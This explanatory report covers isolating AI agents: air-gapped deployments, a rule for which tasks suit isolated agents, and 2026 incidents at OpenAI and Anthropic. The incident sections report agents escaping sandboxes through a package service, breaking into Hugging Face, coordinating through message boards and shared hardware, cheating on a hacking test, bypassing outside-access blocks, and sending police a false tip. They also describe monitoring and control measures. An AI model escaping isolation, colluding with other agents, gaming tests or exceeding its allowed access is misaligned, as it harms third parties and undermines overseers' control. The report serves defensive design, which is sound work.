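Governments already run language models on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet. Fortune (2024) reported in May that Microsoft had put a model based on GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud for American intelligence agencies. A Microsoft executive said it was the first major language model to operate fully separated from the internet. The agencies wanted help understanding and analysing the growing amount of classified information they produce every day.

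Anthropic's Claude was also one of the few models approved for the US Defense Department's classified networks until a recent dispute, according to Fortune (2026). Palantir and Amazon Web Services provided the secure software and cloud services under a 2024 deal. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026), in *Securing Intelligence*, argue that air-gapped systems are a strategic necessity now that so many language models run in the cloud.

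Updates reach these networks slowly. Precision Federal, a contractor that sells such systems, describes bringing in open models through an approved one-way transfer, then verifying each file's digital fingerprint, scanning it and adding it to a register. A matching fingerprint confirms that the file is the approved one, but not that the model is safe. Precision Federal's *On-prem LLM deployment for air-gapped federal environments* (2026) explains that there are no automatic updates, so an organisation keeps its choice of model and hardware for months. The company's list of models includes Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024. A contractor's sales pages are weak evidence of what agencies run, but the delay they describe is plausible. An old model lacks information about recent events, so the network also needs a regular supply of new documents.

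An agent on an air-gapped network still needs its own sandbox and output check, because the air gap doesn't isolate it from the network's other users. There may be thousands of them, with different clearances. If the agent can send messages within the network, an instruction planted in an imported report could make it pass a secret to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

### Tasks that need a live connection

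Some jobs depend on information that doesn't exist yet when the agent starts, or on changing something outside its environment. An agent that buys fuel needs the current price, and an agent that books flights has to reserve a seat before someone else takes it. An agent that handles correspondence sends its output to outsiders, so every reply can carry secrets. The least obvious case is research, where the first document may mention an unfamiliar company that the agent should search for next, and nobody could have gathered those documents in advance.

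A scheduled collector solves part of the problem. For instance, it can bring in fuel prices every hour, which is frequent enough for planning next month's purchases but not for trading. Letting the agent choose what the collector fetches gives up some isolation, and the agent still has to wait for the next run. If the collector runs nightly, five searches that each depend on the previous result take five nights.

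The other common remedy is to have a person approve each request. This works for an occasional booking, where the agent proposes a flight and an employee reserves it on the airline's site, but it works badly for research. GPT-5.4 with CORE made an average of 41.7 searches per question on Wikipedia. At 30 seconds each, approving them would take about 21 minutes, and the person would probably stop reading the requests long before finishing, as users of Claude Code seem to. For correspondence, the person has to check that a draft is correct and reveals nothing confidential, which may take longer than writing a short reply.

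Research is often easier to divide into stages. A connected agent that has no secrets can first gather a broad set of documents, and an isolated agent can then study them alongside the confidential files. Chen and colleagues used a similar method to find misleading pages for their test. A model split each question into about seven simpler searches, and each search returned up to 100 results. The connected agent's searches still reveal the general subject to the search company. The isolated agent can't follow leads that emerge only from the confidential files, but it can list them for a person to pursue.

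### A rule for choosing tasks

Isolation suits a task if someone can gather its inputs beforehand and check its outputs easily. The first condition comes from the search and coding results, where good agents did well if the sandbox contained the evidence or packages they needed. The second comes from the experiments with planted text.

An isolated agent suits tasks that need no live information and have results that are easy to check. Extracting invoice fields and fixing code against existing tests usually meet both conditions. Summarising a long letter needs no live information, but the summary is not easy to check. Booking a flight is easy to check but depends on live information. Research that follows new leads tends to fail both conditions.

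An answer is easy to check if checking it takes much less effort than doing the job by hand. In BrowseComp-Plus, the evidence for one question averages about six documents of roughly 5,200 words each, so checking an answer by reading all of them would take more than two hours. If the agent has to quote the sentences it relied on, a program can confirm that they appear in the documents, and a person can read them in a few minutes. The person should also see the surrounding text, because a genuine quotation may concern the wrong person or year. Quotations don't show what the agent left out, so this method makes it easy to check a single fact but not whether a list is complete.

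The rule matters most when the agent handles secrets. An agent that reads only public documents has little to leak, and a company may reasonably give it a network connection as long as it can't take harmful actions. If a task involves secrets and fails one of the conditions, the company can sometimes change the task, for example by asking for a delivery date and a category instead of a summary, or for a shortlist of suppliers instead of an order.

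## Incident reports: isolated environments that still reached the internet

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported several cases in which AI agents reached the live internet from environments that their developers believed were closed. All of the agents were in research or testing, and most were unreleased models or ran without the safeguards that customers get. They got around the restrictions on their own while trying to complete difficult tasks, without any instructions planted by outsiders.

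An incident report proves that a failure is possible and often identifies the assumption that was wrong. Such reports can't show how often isolation holds, because companies rarely report on environments that stayed isolated and can't report leaks that nobody noticed.

| Case | What the developer assumed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training runs in May and June, and hacking tests in July | Sandboxes without internet access could safely use an internal package service | The service had its own internet connection, and agents could misuse it |
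| An OpenAI training run, 20 September | Name lookups could not reach outside systems | A misconfiguration let some through |
| Anthropic's hacking tests, reported in July and September | The test machines were offline | They were online from the start |

### The package service

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, which had no internet access for some tasks. To let models install software, OpenAI gave the sandboxes access to Artifactory, another company's package manager, which OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could reach the internet to download packages, so it was the only program separating the agents from the internet. It was not confined in Lampson's sense, so the isolation depended on it withstanding anything an agent sent it.

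In July, OpenAI agents that had reached the internet through Artifactory broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents also left each other messages in Artifactory, although OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone. OpenAI could have removed both the route to the internet and the place to leave messages by installing the packages before the agents started, as it does for Codex in the cloud.

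The agents behind the July break-in were taking a test called ExploitGym, which asks a model to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck searched for solutions elsewhere. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring also checked how they had found it, so they carried on needlessly.

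Letting an agent answer "not found" improves security as well as reliability, because an agent that can't complete a task and has no acceptable way to stop has a reason to test the limits of its isolation. OpenAI is now training its models to report broken or impossible tasks, or to stop safely.

The agents' messages to each other had much the same effect as planted text. One agent hesitated over an action that seemed unauthorised, then took it after another agent posted a go-ahead with a deadline. Other agents refused to take part. In a separate case, OpenAI reported that a model told to post its results only to Slack got past a block on outside access to post them on GitHub. The model was following a public benchmark's instructions, which were not written as an attack, instead of its own.

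### Eight weeks of warnings

An agent first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, while OpenAI was training new research models, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed disallowed access later that month. The people who handled an Artifactory outage in early July did not know how significant that access was. They blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. By 8 July the rebuilt service was running and the agents had found another way out. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, 55 days after the first unintended access and four days after Hugging Face publicly announced the break-in.

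The repair fixed the flaws the security team knew about but didn't change the design, so the agents could still use a service that could reach the internet. A company that finds a way out of a sandbox should ask which connection made it possible and whether the agent needs that connection.

OpenAI already had software that monitored models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write down as they work, but it did not run on the July tests. When the company later applied its current monitors to the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This result is encouraging, but the test favored the monitors because OpenAI had improved them knowing what happened in this incident.

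The company also found that ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. An ordinary business that uses a finished product therefore probably faces much less risk from this kind of behaviour. But this is one developer's measurement on one test, and a company that runs an open model in its own harness can't assume the same protection.

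### The August rules

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI had also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then examined each type of work separately before allowing it to resume.

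Under its new design rule, compromising one sandbox or supporting service must not be enough to reach the internet. The July set-up would have broken this rule because nothing behind Artifactory blocked its traffic. A second barrier helps only if the same mistake can't open both, so a firewall that takes its settings from the compromised service would add very little protection.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore remain active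 for about an hour after the system detects a concern, even if both time limits are met.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The company says its new security requirements have also caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### The name-lookup failure

On 20 September, a misconfigured name-lookup service let a model in training send at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI says that a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but that stopping the run took more than two hours.

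Detection was fast here, but the response was too slow to contain a leak. A 256-bit encryption key fits in about 50 letters and digits, so a single short query could carry it. Monitoring can limit an attack that lasts for days, like the one in July, but it can't replace a closed network when the secret is short.

### OpenAI's stored web

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes what the company calls an offline world. During training, its most advanced models now use an indexed collection of cached web pages, similar to the stored snapshot described earlier, instead of live internet access.

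Engadget reports that the agents keep their browsers, code environments and tools for operating a computer, but can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised. They can still practise searching and using websites without reaching real sites. OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", so some tests may still use it.

The stored web did not prevent the September failure. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says that the model found a way outside this offline world, so the stored pages must already have been in use. Stored pages remove the agent's need for a connection, but a separate control has to block the connection.

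OpenAI uses three layers of isolation, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Sandboxes restrict what the model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet. The last layer matters most given what happened in July, because it should also apply to shared services such as a package manager, unless someone makes an exception for them.

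OpenAI then had teams of agents attack the setup. According to Engadget, the agents found a way to signal to each other through shared hardware, in addition to the weaknesses in the remaining connections described earlier. OpenAI says it fixed flaws in several virtual machine programs and added checks for agents that try to collaborate.

The company resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the failure. It said that the attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out other routes, so the company still relies on its monitors to notice an escape and on staff to stop it, which took them over two hours in September.

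OpenAI has set aside computing power to keep attacking its own defences, and it uses the results in safety cases. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict.

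OpenAI has not said what improvements would justify reopening live access. In November, it repeated the rule for training and concluded from the July incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now monitors all internal use of its frontier models that involves tools.

### Anthropic's tests

In Anthropic's July cases, a misconfiguration had left the test machines online, so the agents had no barrier to get past. Anthropic was running hacking exercises in which Claude attacked fictional companies inside what should have been a private network. Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that worked on the tests knew about the error. Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems in three separate incidents.

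An automatic check could catch this mistake. Before each run, a program inside the environment tries to contact an outside address, and the run starts only if the attempt fails. The check should cover name lookups as well as web traffic and repeat whenever someone changes the settings.

A false statement in the prompt may also have made things worse. Anthropic later found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. If an agent believes it is in a simulation, it may treat a real company's server as part of the exercise. Developers should describe the environment accurately and tell the agent which systems it may touch, even when they are confident it can't reach any others. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, for an independent investigation of at least eight weeks.

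Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found that six of them had caused the three incidents. That is about one run in 23,500, but it isn't the failure rate of isolation, because the six don't include runs in which the machine was online but Claude never touched a real system. The runs also aren't independent tests of the network settings, because many runs can share one environment. If 1,000 runs share a misconfigured environment, all 1,000 are exposed. Runs in a correctly configured environment provide no evidence about whether the next one will be configured correctly.

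A later, larger review fits this explanation. It brought the total to four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Anthropic widened its restrictions on 9 October. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company limited live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It moved some public tests offline and abandoned others. It is also fixing or removing training environments that reward models for working around restrictions on their tools.

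The tests behind this decision had live internet access by design, so they were not failures of isolation. Neither was an August case in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately connected it. These cases are evidence of what isolation can prevent. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how Claude Haiku 4.5, working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. If it had been working on a stored copy of the page, the form would not have reached the police. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, a delay the department called unacceptable.

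Anthropic has also built tools that detect and block such behaviour. In testing, the tools stopped all the reported cases, but the company already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence of how well the tools would handle new ones.

### Whether to disconnect the data centre

None of these measures physically disconnects a data centre from the internet. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that doing so would require research teams to work inside data centres around the world. He is unsure that the security benefit would justify such a large cost, especially if one company bore it alone.

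In *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer says that training runs need many tools and other resources, and that thousands of researchers constantly create and change the environments. The engineer still considers sandboxing a tractable problem.

Some security experts are more willing to accept the drawbacks of air-gapped testing. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports their view that it may be essential for models with the strongest hacking abilities, because OpenAI's agents had got past ordinary network restrictions.

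OpenAI considers training without internet access the responsible approach, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Adler's doubts were about physical separation, and OpenAI relies on network controls, so the two don't conflict. Anthropic's restrictions also weaken the worry about one company acting alone, although they apply to evaluations and OpenAI's rule mainly to training.

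RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes stricter separation, using data centres with one-way links. RAND says companies could build these data centres today with proven technology. They would protect finished models from hostile governments while the models answer requests, and they are not designed for training. RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would make them unsuitable for many purposes.

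Fixed software would seriously hinder researchers who change their environments every day. It would be much less of a problem for a hacking test, because the tasks and packages are a set list that someone can install beforehand. Physical disconnection therefore makes more sense for testing the most dangerous abilities than for training in general.

An air gap would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but agents could still have used the message board inside OpenAI's network. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown doubts that an air gap would stop models from communicating, because nearby computers can signal through heat. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He’s Right*, thinks there are more realistic threats to deal with first.

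Adler's objection is much weaker for a small system, because the burden he describes comes from the number of people who need to work inside the closed environment. An accounts department could run its invoice reader on one disconnected server behind a data diode, and someone would need to go to the server only to update the software, perhaps twice a year.
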